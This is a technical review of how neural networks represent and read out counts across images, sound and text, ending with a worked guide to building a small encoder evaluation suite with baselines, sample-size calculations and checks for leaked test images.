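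Probes can find information that the model doesn't use. Che and colleagues used activation patching to find which tokens the answer depends on at each layer. They ran Qwen2.5-VL on a picture with, say, five dots and stored the features. Then they ran it on a matching picture with three dots, replacing one group of tokens' features at one layer with the stored ones. If the answer changed from three to five, those tokens carried the count at that layer.

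In 100 such pairs, the image tokens carried the count up to about layer 15 of 28. Their influence then dropped sharply, while the last token's influence rose to a peak at layer 23. Replacing the words of the question had almost no effect. Che and colleagues conclude that the count moves from the image to the last token between layers 15 and 22.

Replacing all the image tokens in the early layers reveals little, because it is nearly the same as swapping the picture. It is more useful to find where the swap stops working. The method also picks up any other difference between the two pictures, including the total black area.

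Another method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's output to see which words rank highest there. The correct number entered the top ten between layers 19 and 26 and ranked first by layers 27 and 28. Only 43 of the 784 attention heads mattered much for the answer. One in layer 19 focused on the objects in the image, and its output corresponded to number words. Another in layer 26 paid little attention to the image, but its output closely matched the final answer, so it seems to collect information from earlier heads.

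### Objects further away

All of these pictures have large, clear objects. The driving study varied how small the objects looked by placing pedestrians or traffic barrels 5 to 50 metres away in simulated street scenes. The scenes contained zero to four of these objects and were otherwise identical. The study tested the probes on a town that was not in their training data, which is harder than testing them on new pictures from the same generator.

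The table shows accuracy at 5 metres for three of the six models. Random guessing gives 20%.

| Model | Objects | Probe on the image network | Probe on the last token, final layer | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | Pedestrians | 72.8% | 88.9% | 86.5% |
| Ovis2.5 | Barrels | 94.6% | 98.4% | 86.8% |
| InternVL3.5 | Pedestrians | 61.3% | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| InternVL3.5 | Barrels | 73.8% | 96.1% | 74.2% |
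| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion weights | Pedestrians | 74.4% | 88.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion weights | Barrels | 87.0% | 97.6% | 88.0% |

The study separates two kinds of error. In a perceptual failure, even a probe cannot read the answer from the last layer. In a cognitive failure, the probe can read it but the model still answers wrongly, as InternVL3.5 often did with barrels. One possible, trivial cause is that the vocabulary contains many near-duplicates of each answer, such as "tw" for "two", which can draw probability away from the intended word. A simple classifier that read a few of these words closed most of the gap between the probe and the model, but only in some cases.

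Probe accuracy fell with distance, and the gap between near and far objects first appeared in the image network. The middle layers of the language model then made the count easier for the probe to read at almost every distance, so the gap mostly remained. At 30 metres, a barrel measures only 34 × 43 pixels in a 1,920 × 1,080 image.

Two further tests suggest that the probes found something general. Probes trained only on simulated pedestrians at 5 metres counted pedestrians correctly in 62% to 90% of 52 real photographs, depending on the model. When the researchers shifted a model's features along the probe's direction from "one" to "two", five of the six models changed their descriptions from one pedestrian to two in 74% to 98% of valid cases. The researchers tried five shift strengths and counted a case as a success if any of them worked, which makes success more likely. The sixth model,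 fine-tuned for driving, changed its description in only 3 of 38 cases, although its probes also predicted the count well.

### Where the count is lost

When an image contains a few large, separate objects, the studies agree that the image network is not the main problem. The count, or the objects that make it up, can still be read inside the language model even when its answer is wrong. This fits what Fu and colleagues found on tasks other than counting, where tuning the language model usually helped most. For distant objects, information is first lost in the image network, and better use of its features can only partly make up for this.

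The connector between the two seems to matter less. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *SAVERA* that counts were easier to read from DINOv2's original features than from the version they had adapted for a language model. In the driving study, the connectors of Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5 also made the count slightly harder to read, but later layers recovered it. Later layers can't restore lost information, so the connectors had only made the count less accessible.

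The studies disagree about how much information about the count the language model retains. Pang and colleagues argue that it keeps the exact count until it has to state it. When Che and colleagues plotted the features of dot pictures in two dimensions, one to four dots formed separate clusters, but the clusters for larger numbers overlapped. Such plots distort distances, so the overlap may not mean that the model confuses those counts. El-Shangiti's classifiers could separate all the counts up to nine in the larger Qwen3-VL.

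For larger numbers, the evidence that the quantity is intact comes from stone detectors and the comparison test, so the small Go model may fail at adding up the stones rather than at naming the total. A regression on its last token, trained on boards with up to 49 stones and tested on boards with 50 to 99, would help decide between the two. If the regression succeeded, the total would be present and the model's failure would lie in naming it, but if the regression failed, the result would be less conclusive.

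## Tests that span images, sound, text and sensor data

A network that counts well in one modality can count badly in another. For example, a small Go model counted characters in text up to 99 but stones on a board only up to 49. There is much better evidence that one training method works in several modalities than that one set of weights transfers an ability between them.

### One training method, repeated for each kind of data

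*DABS* (Tamkin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for training methods that use no labels. It has seven collections of data, called domains. Some differ in modality, such as speech and wearable sensor readings, and others only in subject, such as photographs and chest X-rays, which are both images.

Researchers entering a method must use the same network design, learning objective and readout on all seven collections. Only a small input module may differ. It cuts images into patches, or looks up each piece of text in a table, so that the network always receives a sequence of vectors. They may not use alterations that suit only some data, such as cropping photographs.

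Tamkin and colleagues tried two objectives of their own, with a 12-layer transformer.

- e-Mix blends the vectors of two inputs, λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with λ drawn at random between 0.5 and 1. The network learns to give the blend features that resemble those of both inputs, in proportion to their shares.
- ShED picks 15% of the vectors in an input and shuffles them among themselves. The network learns to tell which ones moved.

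A new network was trained on each collection and then tested with linear probes. The scores below are averages over each collection's downstream tasks, mostly in percent accuracy. The X-ray scores are areas under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 50.

| Data | Downstream tasks | Untrained network | e-Mix | ShED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Recognising birds, flowers, traffic signs and so on | 9.9 | 25.6 | 17.9 |
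| Speech | Recognising speakers, words and commands | 24.9 | 41.8 | 36.5 |
| English text | Sentiment, paraphrase, inference and so on | 42.3 | 44.1 | 48.4 |
| Text in seven languages | Spotting paraphrases | 58.1 | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| Wearable sensors | Naming the wearer's activity | 69.8 | 79.5 | 88.7 |
| Chest X-rays | Five diagnoses | 68.1 | 72.4 | 74.5 |
| Images with text | Matching captions, checking answers | 51.4 | 54.3 | 53.4 |

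(The benchmark's own summary switches the two methods' scores for the seven languages. The figures here are averages of its results for each language.)

Pre-training helped in 13 of the 14 cases, by about 2 to 19 points. The gains were small on the two collections where every task has two possible answers and guessing scores 50%. e-Mix, which is based on methods for images, did better on photographs, while ShED, which is based on a method for text, did better on both text collections.

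Which method does better can also vary between datasets in the same collection, and an average doesn't show this. On traffic signs, e-Mix raised accuracy from 14.3% to 65.1%, while ShED raised it only to 27.5%. On textures, ShED reached 18.4%, while e-Mix reached 8.8%, barely above the untrained network's 7.4%.

The "untrained network" here is a frozen network with random weights and a probe on top. Tamkin and colleagues do not report results for a network trained from scratch on the labels, which would be a stronger baseline, so we can't tell from these scores whether pre-training would beat ordinary training.

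Another limitation of the large gain on sensor data is that the network was pre-trained and tested on the same dataset. *BenchHAR* (2026), a benchmark for recognising activities from sensor data, argues that access to the target dataset during training is a common flaw in this field, and it excludes target datasets from training. For X-rays, *DABS* includes a second source of images, and the gain there was similar, from 57.0 to 63.0 with e-Mix and 63.7 with ShED.

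Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *data2vec*, got much stronger results from a single objective. Their method keeps two copies of a network. One copy, the teacher, receives the whole input. The other, the student, receives the input with parts masked and learns to predict the teacher's features for those parts. After each step, the teacher's weights Δ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

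Δ ← τΔ + (1 − τ)θ

with τ close to 1. Because the targets are features instead of pixels or words, the same objective works for any data the network can take in. Baevski and colleagues trained separate networks on photographs, speech and text, and fine-tuned them on standard tests.

| Test | data2vec | Closest comparable method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, base-size network | 84.2% | 84.0% |
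| Errors in transcribing speech, 10 minutes of labelled audio | 12.3% | 15.3% |
| Errors in transcribing speech, 960 hours of labelled audio | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Average on GLUE, a set of English language tasks | 82.7 | 82.5 |

This is good evidence that one learning objective can match or beat specialised ones for images, speech and text. But other parts of the method differed between the three. The team masked 60% of image patches, about 49% of speech and 15% of text tokens, and averaged the teacher's last six layers for images, eight for speech and ten for text. They also cropped, flipped and recoloured the photographs, which the *DABS* rules would forbid. Someone with a new kind of data would have to find these settings again, and *DABS* was designed to measure the effort this takes.

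In *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a rule for changing a network's weights until it produced useful features on images. They then used the rule to train a network on film reviews, starting from random weights, so only the rule carried over from images. The trained network improved on a random one by almost 10%, although its absolute accuracy was low. After much longer training on images, the rule got worse at text, so it had begun to specialise.

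### One set of weights, two versions of the same scene

A network's weights can be reused directly on a new data type if the new data can be converted to the format the network was trained on. For example, an image network can process sound as a plot of its frequencies over time. One of the strongest entries in HEAR, a 2021 competition for sound networks, started from the weights of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. But it was then trained on a large set of labelled sounds, and the competition had no version without the ImageNet training, so the result doesn't show whether that training helped.

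A cleaner test is to present the same facts in two modalities, then train the model on one and test it on the other. *TRAVLR* (Chow, Tan and Kan, 2021) does this with computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes on a six-by-six grid. A program stores each scene and produces an image and a caption that lists every object, such as "There is a red circle at A 1". Either is enough to answer a question about the scene, so researchers can remove the other.

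In the counting task, the model judges whether a statement such as "There are 3 circle objects" is true. The test scenes combine numbers and attributes in ways that the training scenes don't. For example, training might include two circles and three triangles, while three circles appear only in the test.

Chow and colleagues fine-tuned four image-and-text models on 8,000 examples for this task. The scores are F1, and random guessing gives about 50.

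| Model | Images → images | Images → captions | Captions → captions | Captions → images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | 83.7 | 46.8 | 99.8 | 42.3 |
| UNITER | 74.6 | 47.7 | 98.6 | 42.3 |
| LXMERT | 83.7 | 33.3 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| ALBEF | 59.2 | 32.7 | 99.8 | 43.9 |

(The first word in each heading is the training modality and the second is the test modality.)

None of the four models transferred across modalities on any of the four tasks, and no cross-modal score was above 50 in either direction. Three of the tasks cover positions, quantifiers such as "all" and comparisons of two counts.

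Some of these failures are uninformative. LXMERT never learned the counting task from captions, so it had no counting ability to transfer. Its score of 33.5 is what a model gets by always answering "true", if the F1 score is averaged over the two answers. VisualBERT and UNITER are better evidence, because they learned the task in each modality and still could not transfer it between modalities.

Training on both versions at once did not help either. When Chow and colleagues then removed the caption, the four models scored between 33.5 and 43.9 on counting, so they had apparently learned to use the caption and not the picture.

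These are small models from 2021 or earlier, and their failure concerns a skill learned in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on captions rewards any solution that works on captions, including one that depends on the wording. The pre-trained features might still represent number similarly in both modalities. A direct test would be to train a linear probe on frozen image features and apply it to caption features.

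### When the picture is easier, and when the text is

In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) asked whether learning to process images improves a language model's handling of text. The model has to count rectangles and trapeziums, given either a picture or the program that draws it, which has one line of code per edge, in random order. An answer is correct only if both counts are right.

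Singh and colleagues made a controlled comparison of language models before and after image training, pairing Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL and Mistral Nemo with Pixtral. The image-trained versions did well on the pictures. On the code, they did about as badly as the text-only versions, whether or not the models had worked examples or could reason in writing first. Linear probes trained to predict the number of each shape from the models' features for the code also did about equally well on both versions.

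The paper excluded a third pair, built on LLaVA, because it scored 6% on the pictures and 7% on the code. Scenes are described as having one to eight shapes, with each number equally likely and each shape equally likely to be of either kind. The most common answers, such as one rectangle and one trapezium, are therefore each correct about 6% of the time (1/8 × 1/2). LLaVA did about as well on both versions as it would have by always giving one of these answers, so comparing its two scores would have been meaningless.

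Singh and colleagues tested whether language models could gain anything more from pictures. They took a smaller Qwen2.5-VL and trained a copy to produce, from the code alone, the internal features that the original produced from the picture. There was no mention of counting in the training, which used at most four shapes per scene. The copy counted better from code on scenes of up to eight shapes, though the gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.1%. Features for one modality can thus improve performance in another, but ordinary image training did not produce this improvement. The evidence comes from one synthetic task, and the copy was trained on the same kind of scene that it was tested on.

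Counting was easier from pictures in *A Failure of Imagination*, but *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) found that models were considerably less accurate with images than with text. In its counting task, the text version lists the objects ("car flower banana ...") and asks how many bananas there are, and the image version shows the same objects.

Nikankin and colleagues then located the components that each version relied on, in three vision-language models and five tasks including counting. On average, the two versions shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero where the model processed the image or the list, 12% where it processed the question and 38% where it produced the answer.

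Components that overlap little can still perform the same computation, so the study also swapped groups of components between the image and text versions. Swapping the parts that process the data severely hurt performance, while swapping the parts that handle the question or produce the answer made little difference. The models seem to extract a count differently from images and from text, but to treat it in much the same way afterwards. Feeding image features from later layers back into earlier ones closed about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text on average, without any training.

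The two studies reached different conclusions about which modality is easier because they used different kinds of text. A list already separates the objects, so the model only has to match words, whereas with shuffled drawing code it must assemble the edges into shapes before it can count them.

### Counting voices and counting words

Outside vision, the best-known counting task for frozen features is LibriCount, part of the HEAR suite. Turian, Shier and colleagues (2022) tested 29 sound networks on the suite's 19 tasks, which cover speech, music and everyday noises. They froze each network and trained a small neural network on its features, which is slightly more flexible than a linear probe.

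LibriCount consists of 5,720 five-second clips that simulate a cocktail party. Each clip contains between zero and ten people talking, and the label is the number of people. With 11 possible answers, guessing scores about 9.1% if the counts are equally common. The best network on the task was BYOL-S, which was trained on unlabelled speech. It beat combinations of speech networks with more than a billion weights, although it has only 5.3 million.

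Loudness is a confound in LibriCount, much as total area is in dot images. According to *Unify Variables in Neural Scaling Laws for General Audio Representations* (2025), its makers mixed random recordings of different speakers at equal levels, and all speakers talk for most of the clip. If each voice has the same power, n voices have about n times the power of one, so a second voice adds 3 decibels and a tenth adds about 0.5. Unless the makers rescaled the finished clips, features that record only loudness would support scores well above chance (9.1%), especially for small counts. Silence is another cue, because pauses between words disappear as more people talk. A controlled version would equalise the loudness of the clips and then test the readout on clips with a different mixture of levels.

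The captions in *TRAVLR* give text encoders a counting task. Chow and colleagues fine-tuned two text-only networks on these captions. RoBERTa scored 99.8 and BERT scored 98.9, compared with about 50 for guessing. Counting items in a short, regular list is evidently easy for such networks.

A task that compares two counts separated the models better. The model judges whether a statement such as "There are more circles than squares" is true. The two counts differed by one to three in training and by more in the test. RoBERTa still scored 99.9, but BERT fell from 99.6 to 68.5. A network with a sense of quantity should do better on nine against two than on five against four, so BERT had probably learned something about the particular pairs of numbers. VisualBERT, UNITER and LXMERT lost 21 to 28 points on the image version of the test. Ordinary test scenes had not revealed this weakness in either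 text or images.

### Why two scores for "counting" are rarely comparable

*UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines counting questions about images, documents and sound recordings in one benchmark, with the same instructions and scoring rules throughout. The results for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, show that this shared format does little to settle whether a learned feature extractor generalises across data types.

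| | Images | Text | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 20.3% | 63.3% | 31.0% |
| Average error | 90.0 | 30.5 | 1.1 |
| Questions with a usable answer | 100% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| Questions that need only direct counting | 85.4% | 26.4% | 64.0% |

The model gives the exact count most often in text, but its average error is lowest in sound, by a wide margin. These scores do not safely rank the data types, because the counts differ so much in size. The images include crowds that average 356 people, while the everyday sound clips average 1.56 events. Half the text questions have an answer of four or less, but the largest answer is 71,176.

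Gemini's average error on the sound test also leaves out the hard cases, because Gemini gave usable answers only to questions that need direct counting. Even on those questions, its error of 1.1 is poor. If every clip contains at least one event, always answering "one" would give an average error of 0.56, slightly better than the 0.6 of the best model in the test.

A simple correction removes differences in the chance level:

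corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

When accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, 60% becomes 0.20 on a true-or-false task and 0.56 on LibriCount. This makes the scores fairer to compare but doesn't equalise the difficulty, since ten overlapping voices are harder to separate than three circles on a grid. Difficulty also depends on the range of counts. In *AV-Reasoner* (2025), a study of counting in video and sound, openly available models were fairly accurate up to five and became erratic beyond that.

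A shared generator stores each scene and writes it out as an image, a caption or a sound, so the labels, the spread of counts and the held-out range are identical in every version. Researchers can also compare answers scene by scene. If a model scores 70% on two versions, it may be failing on the same scenes in both, which suggests a shared difficulty with number, or on different scenes, which suggests a difficulty with the input.

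To test the second possibility, it helps to check whether the model took in the input at all. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) presents the same questions in different modalities. It also scores models on only the questions whose text they had read correctly from the image. This hardly changed the models' consistency, so misreading was not the main cause of the inconsistency.

Tests that ask for the answer in another modality need more care. In a counting task from *XModBench* (2025), a video shows a person jumping three times, and the question asks for twice that number. The candidate answers may be sound clips, one of which contains six jumps. A model can fail by miscounting the jumps in the video or in the clips. Giving the same candidates as text, such as "6 times", separates the two errors.

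Even when the same generator produces every version of a task, the versions may differ in difficulty, and each has its own shortcuts. A network can estimate a count from total area in an image, loudness in a recording, or length in a caption that names every object. Comparing gains over an untrained network is therefore safer than comparing raw scores. If a pre-trained network beats an untrained one by 30 points on images and by 5 on sound, the features have added more on images, provided that neither baseline was already close to the maximum. Varying the difficulty within each version, for instance by adding distracting objects or voices, shows whether that still holds when the task gets harder.

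## Building a small test suite, step by step

This suite tests an image encoder pre-trained on photographs. It has six tasks, which one person can run on a single graphics card.

### The claim and the tasks that could refute it

It is best to write the claim down before choosing tasks, because a claim written afterwards tends to fit whatever the encoder did well. For example:

With 1,000 labelled images per task, a linear probe on the encoder's frozen features beats the same probe on an untrained copy of the encoder by at least five points. This holds for photographs, for images from other instruments, for counting and for comparing shapes.

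The five-point margin is arbitrary, but fixing it in advance stops anyone from calling a one-point lead a success. The claim covers four kinds of task, so the suite needs at least one of each, since results on four photograph datasets could not refute the part about counting.

For the real images, the published VTAB scores show where pre-training has room to help. The accuracies below are from Zhai and colleagues, who fine-tuned each network on 1,000 labelled images with their larger tuning budget.

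| Task | Images | Possible answers | From scratch | Pre-trained on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | photographs of cats and dogs | 37 | 48.0% | 90.4% |
| Textures | photographs of surfaces | 47 | 46.4% | 65.9% |
| Resisc45 | aerial images | 45 | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| Lymph nodes | microscope scans | 2 | 77.0% | 80.2% |
| Counting | generated | 1 to 12 | new task | new task |
| Same or different | generated | 2 | new task | new task |

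EuroSAT, the other satellite dataset in VTAB, is a worse choice than Resisc45 because the from-scratch network already reaches 91.5% on it. The retina dataset is unsuitable because the from-scratch network's 73.4% is no better than always answering "no disease". The lymph node task also leaves little room for improvement over the from-scratch network, so the claim may well fail there.

### The counting generator

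The program draws 1 to 12 black discs on a plain light background in images of 224 by 224 pixels. It makes three sets of images, each with a different rule for disc size. Probes are trained only on images with 1 to 8 discs.

| Size rule | Radius with 1 disc | Radii with 8 discs | Radii with 12 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal size: 8 pixels each | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Equal total area: 16/√n pixels each | 16 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
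| Equal total perimeter, mixed sizes: radii add up to 96 pixels, and one disc takes 30% to 60% of that | 96 | one of 29 to 58, the rest 5.5 to 9.6 | one of 29 to 58, the rest 3.5 to 6.1 |

In the equal-area set, the discs in every image have the same total area as four discs from the equal-size set. A probe that learned to count by area on the equal-size set will therefore output "4" for every image, which is wrong for all the images with 9 to 12 discs. If the total area matched twelve discs instead, the same probe would always output "12" and be right on a quarter of those images.

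The third set includes a large disc because area and perimeter together determine the exact number of discs when they are all equal. With the random share, P²/(4πA) lies between 2.7 and 7.4 for twelve discs and between 2.3 and 3.0 for three, so it no longer determines the count. But the smallest discs are only 7 pixels wide, so an encoder that fails only on this set may simply be missing small objects.

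None of the three rules controls how far the group of discs spreads. *Role of Lateral Inhibition on Visual Number Sense* adds a set in which the items always fill a pentagon of the same size. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* balances dot size, total area and spread against each other in eight conditions, but its training set has 36,000 images. Using three sets is a compromise that keeps the suite small.

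For each size rule, the program draws 1,000 training images, 125 for each count from 1 to 8. A probe is trained on 800 of these, and the other 200 are used to choose its settings. Each of the three probes is then evaluated on the test images from all three rules.

Half of the test images look like the training images. The other half show squares, triangles and five-pointed stars in random colours, on colour gradients and woven textures, with sizes adjusted so that each size rule still holds. Stars are useful because P²/(4πA) is about 3.7 for a single star, so a probe that relies on this quantity will badly overestimate the count. With 60 images for each combination of count, size rule and look, the test set has 12 × 3 × 2 × 60 = 4,320 images.

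### Scoring counts the probe has not seen

The main readout is a linear regression because it can predict counts above 8. The researcher rounds its output to the nearest whole number. Because El-Shangiti and colleagues got poor counts from this kind of readout, the researcher also trains an eight-way classifier and scores it on counts 1 to 8. If the classifier succeeds on those counts and the regression fails, the features encode the count but not linearly, and the regression's results for 9 to 12 are weak evidence about the encoder.

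The encoder also has to supply one list of numbers per image, either its summary token or the average over all patches. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, compared the two when reading object positions from DINOv3 features of drawn scenes. Averaging helped with small objects and hurt with large ones. The discs here are mostly small, so the average is the better default, but every network has to use the same method.

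Exact accuracy is too strict on its own. When Che and colleagues tested their fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on 11 to 20 dots, it gave the exact count for only 48% of images but was within one for 93%. Three figures are worth reporting for counts 9 to 12:

- The average error. A probe that answers "8" for everything above its range is off by 2.5 on average, so only an error well below that suggests extrapolation.
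- The share of answers within one of the true count.
- The rise in the average answer from nine objects to twelve. It should be close to 3, and a probe that levels off will show a rise near zero.

A regression can also fail on the new look simply because the features change scale. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on scenes in one drawing style and tested them on scenes with the same layouts in another. The probes' predictions still correlated with the true positions (0.65, against 0.91 within one style), but the change in scale pushed R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, as low as −58.8. It helps to report the correlation and a recalibrated score as well as R². To recalibrate, one fits a new slope and offset to the probe's output on half of the new-look images and scores the other half.

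### The shape task

Each image shows two closed outlines, which the program makes by joining twelve random points and scaling the result to a fixed area. In half of the images, the outlines are identical except for position. In the other half, the second outline is unrelated to the first, a copy with four corners moved, or a copy with one corner moved. The training set again has 1,000 images, with thin black outlines and all three degrees of difference. The test images have either the same style of outline or filled, coloured shapes on textured backgrounds.

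The design varies the amount of difference because this probably explains much of the gap between the two published scores for CLIP's transformer on this task. The test set again has 4,320 images, with 720 for each combination of look and difference.

### Baselines

| Baseline | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Chance, and always giving the commonest answer | The score reflects how often each answer occurs |
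| A regression on the total area of the objects | The counting score comes from the amount of ink |
| The same probe on an untrained copy of the encoder | The score comes from the network's design and the number of features |
| The same network trained from scratch on the 1,000 images | Fine-tuning learned the task without help from pre-training |
| The same probe trained on shuffled labels | The test images leaked into training, or the code has a bug |

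The area baseline should get the true area from the program, which is better information than any network has. This baseline will score perfectly on the equal-size set, so the encoder's scores on the other two sets matter more.

The baseline researchers most often underestimate is the untrained network. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a linear probe recovered two hidden quantities almost perfectly from an untrained network once the network had about 100 features. Replacing the probe with a search for number-selective units would not help, since untrained networks have them too. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) found that 16.9% of units were number-selective before training and 10.5% were after it.

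The baseline must also be tuned fairly. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of retinal images, uses the same probe configuration for every encoder, including the strength of the penalty on large weights. Untrained features vary much less than trained ones, so the same penalty restricts their probe more. With a fixed penalty, Kutluozen and colleagues got an R² of 0.88 for DINOv3 and 0.33 for its untrained copy. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the untrained copy's R² to 0.66 and removed about half of the gap. Each network should therefore have its own penalty, chosen from the same list.

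The from-scratch baseline is easy to beat on the shape task, because the randomly initialised networks that Tartaglini and colleagues trained on squiggles still performed at chance after far more than 1,000 images.

With shuffled labels and 2,880 test images for counts 1 to 8, the score should fall between about 11.3% and 13.7% by chance, so a score of 20% means something is broken.

### Readouts, seeds and tuning

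The researcher tests each encoder on every task with both a linear probe and fine-tuning, and adds zero-shot prompts if the encoder has a matching text network. For each combination of encoder, readout and task, the researcher tries the same 20 settings and picks the one that performs best on the 200 validation images. For the counting task, the validation images must contain only counts 1 to 8, because counts 9 to 12 are no longer held out if they are used to choose settings.

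Each chosen setting then runs with five seeds, as in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026), which reports the mean and standard deviation. For a penalised linear probe, each seed must also draw a new set of 1,000 training images. The probe has one best solution for a given training set, so changing only its starting weights gives the same result five times and a misleading standard deviation of zero.

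Counting has three training sets, which makes eight in total. With two starting points (pre-trained and random weights) and 25 runs of each combination, fine-tuning takes 8 × 2 × 25 = 400 runs. Zhai and colleagues needed about three hours to fine-tune and evaluate a ResNet-50 on all of VTAB with a graphics card from 2016. If that covers one run on each of the 19 tasks, 400 runs would take about 63 hours. A large transformer would take longer, but newer cards are much faster. The probes add little time, because the encoder processes each image only once.

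### How many test images

An accuracy p measured on n images has a 95% interval of roughly

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

At 55% accuracy on 500 images, the standard error is 2.2 points and the interval is ±4.4 points. A single cell, meaning one count under one size rule and look, has only 60 images, so its interval is about ±13 points and it is useful only for spotting patterns. This formula is unreliable near 0% or 100%, where the Wilson interval is a better choice.

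Comparing two encoders takes more images. Suppose they score 55% and 58%, and the test should detect the difference 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each encoder sees its own independent images, each needs

n = 7.85 × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 0.03² ≈ 4,300

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the two error rates. The 4,320 images in each generated test set come from this calculation. For counts 1 to 8 in the new look alone there are 1,440 images, which is enough to detect a gap of about five points.

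The number usually falls if both encoders see the same images, because they tend to fail on the same hard ones. Only images that exactly one of them gets right tell them apart. If D is the share of such images, the requirement becomes

n = 7.85 × (D − 0.03²) / 0.03²

If the encoders' errors are independent, D is about 49% and n is again about 4,300. If D is 20%, n is about 1,740. The matching significance test is McNemar's, which uses only the images where one encoder is right and the other is wrong.

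Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that a smaller number, 969 questions, can detect a three-point gap, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. But his example assumes that each score is a probability between 0 and 1. If answers are scored as right or wrong, the same formula gives about 3,900, with the other assumptions unchanged.

All of these formulas assume the images are independent. If the program renders one arrangement of discs in both looks, the two images are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes the interval too narrow. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The simplest solution is to draw a new arrangement for every image.

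The interval also accounts only for the choice of test images. A probe trained on a different 1,000 labels would score differently, and the spread of scores across the five seeds measures this variation. If the standard deviation of those scores is two points, their average is uncertain by about ±2.5 points, however many test images there are.

Comparing two encoders on several tasks raises the risk of a false alarm. If they are equally good, testing them on six tasks at the 5% level gives a 26% chance that at least one difference looks significant. Holm's correction controls this risk by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on. Chandrahas (2026) presents *evalci*, a free Python library that does these calculations, and applies the correction to published scores of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between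 neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The claim at the start of this section needs no correction because it fails if any one of its comparisons fails.

### Why the tasks come before the average

Suppose two encoders get these scores:

| Encoder | Pets | Textures | Aerial | Lymph nodes | Counting | Same or different | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 88% | 84% | 45% | 52% | 72.3% |
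| B | 85% | 70% | 84% | 82% | 62% | 51% | 72.3% |

The averages are identical, but A is better at recognising things and B is clearly better at counting. Leaving out the counting task would put A ahead by 3.4 points, so the choice of tasks can decide which encoder wins, as Dehghani and colleagues showed on VTAB. The average also doesn't show that both encoders are close to guessing on the shape task, where chance is 50%. The error on counts 9 to 12 isn't a percentage, so it doesn't belong in the average.

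### Checking for leaked test images

An encoder may have trained on the test images, which would inflate its score. If the pre-training images are public, you can check for this in several steps.

1. Compare cryptographic hashes, which match only if two files are identical, and perceptual hashes, which also match after small changes such as resizing.
2. Compute features for all images with a network trained to detect copies, and flag pairs above a similarity threshold. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025), in *FineVision*, used a cosine similarity of 0.95.
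3. Run the same comparison between the test set's own training and test images.
4. Score the encoder with and without the flagged images.

Wiedmann and colleagues checked four collections of training data for vision-language models against 66 benchmarks. Between 1% and 3% of the training images also appeared in the benchmarks. After they removed these images and retrained, average scores fell by 1.6 to 3.7 points, which is as large as many of the differences papers report between models.

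The dataset's own split can be the bigger problem. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined two public sets of brain scans. In one, 28.8% of the test images had a near-duplicate among the training images, and in the other, 22.3% were byte-for-byte copies. A probe can score well on such data by remembering individual scans. The duplicate detector found no matches in a set of chest X-rays, so it wasn't flagging all medical images as alike.

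A match doesn't always inflate the score. *MMATR-X* (2026), a satellite-image encoder, had 160 test images in its pre-training data, and removing them from the test lowered its score by only 0.1 points. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that CLIP recognised 69% of sketches that had duplicates in its training data and 35% of those without a close match. Some of that gap is probably due to easier sketches rather than memorisation, because overall accuracy fell only slightly when they removed the most similar images from the training data and retrained the network. Step 4 therefore needs a comparison network that never saw the images. If that network also does better on the flagged images, they are just easier.

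None of this is possible when the pre-training data are secret, as they are for many current encoders. Images generated after an encoder's release can't have been in its training data, but it may have trained on similar ones, because developers now train on counting examples. New images also can't undo meta-overfitting, the selection of methods that suit a popular test, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats as a form of contamination.

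Using new shapes and textures in the counting task helps to detect whether an encoder was trained on similar images, provided they change for each evaluation. If an encoder scores much higher on black dots than on the new shapes, part of its score on the dots may come from such training, though the new shapes may also be harder to count. Comparing the untrained network's scores on the two gives a rough estimate of how much harder they are.

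### What each outcome supports

In the table below, a network passes a task if it beats the relevant baseline by the five points in the claim. For counts 9 to 12, it passes if its average error is well below 2.5 and its answers keep rising with the count.

| Outcome | Claim it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The probe passes on trained features and does badly on untrained ones | Pre-training made the answer readable by a weighted sum | Whether test images leaked |
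| The probe does equally well on trained and untrained features | The network's design is enough for this task, and pre-training added nothing measurable | A harder version of the task |
| The probe passes and zero-shot prompts fail | The image features contain the answer, but the text features don't line up with it | Other wordings, though these rarely close a large gap |
| The probe passes on equal-sized discs and fails on equal total area | The probe uses area, so there is no evidence of counting | A probe trained on the equal-area set |
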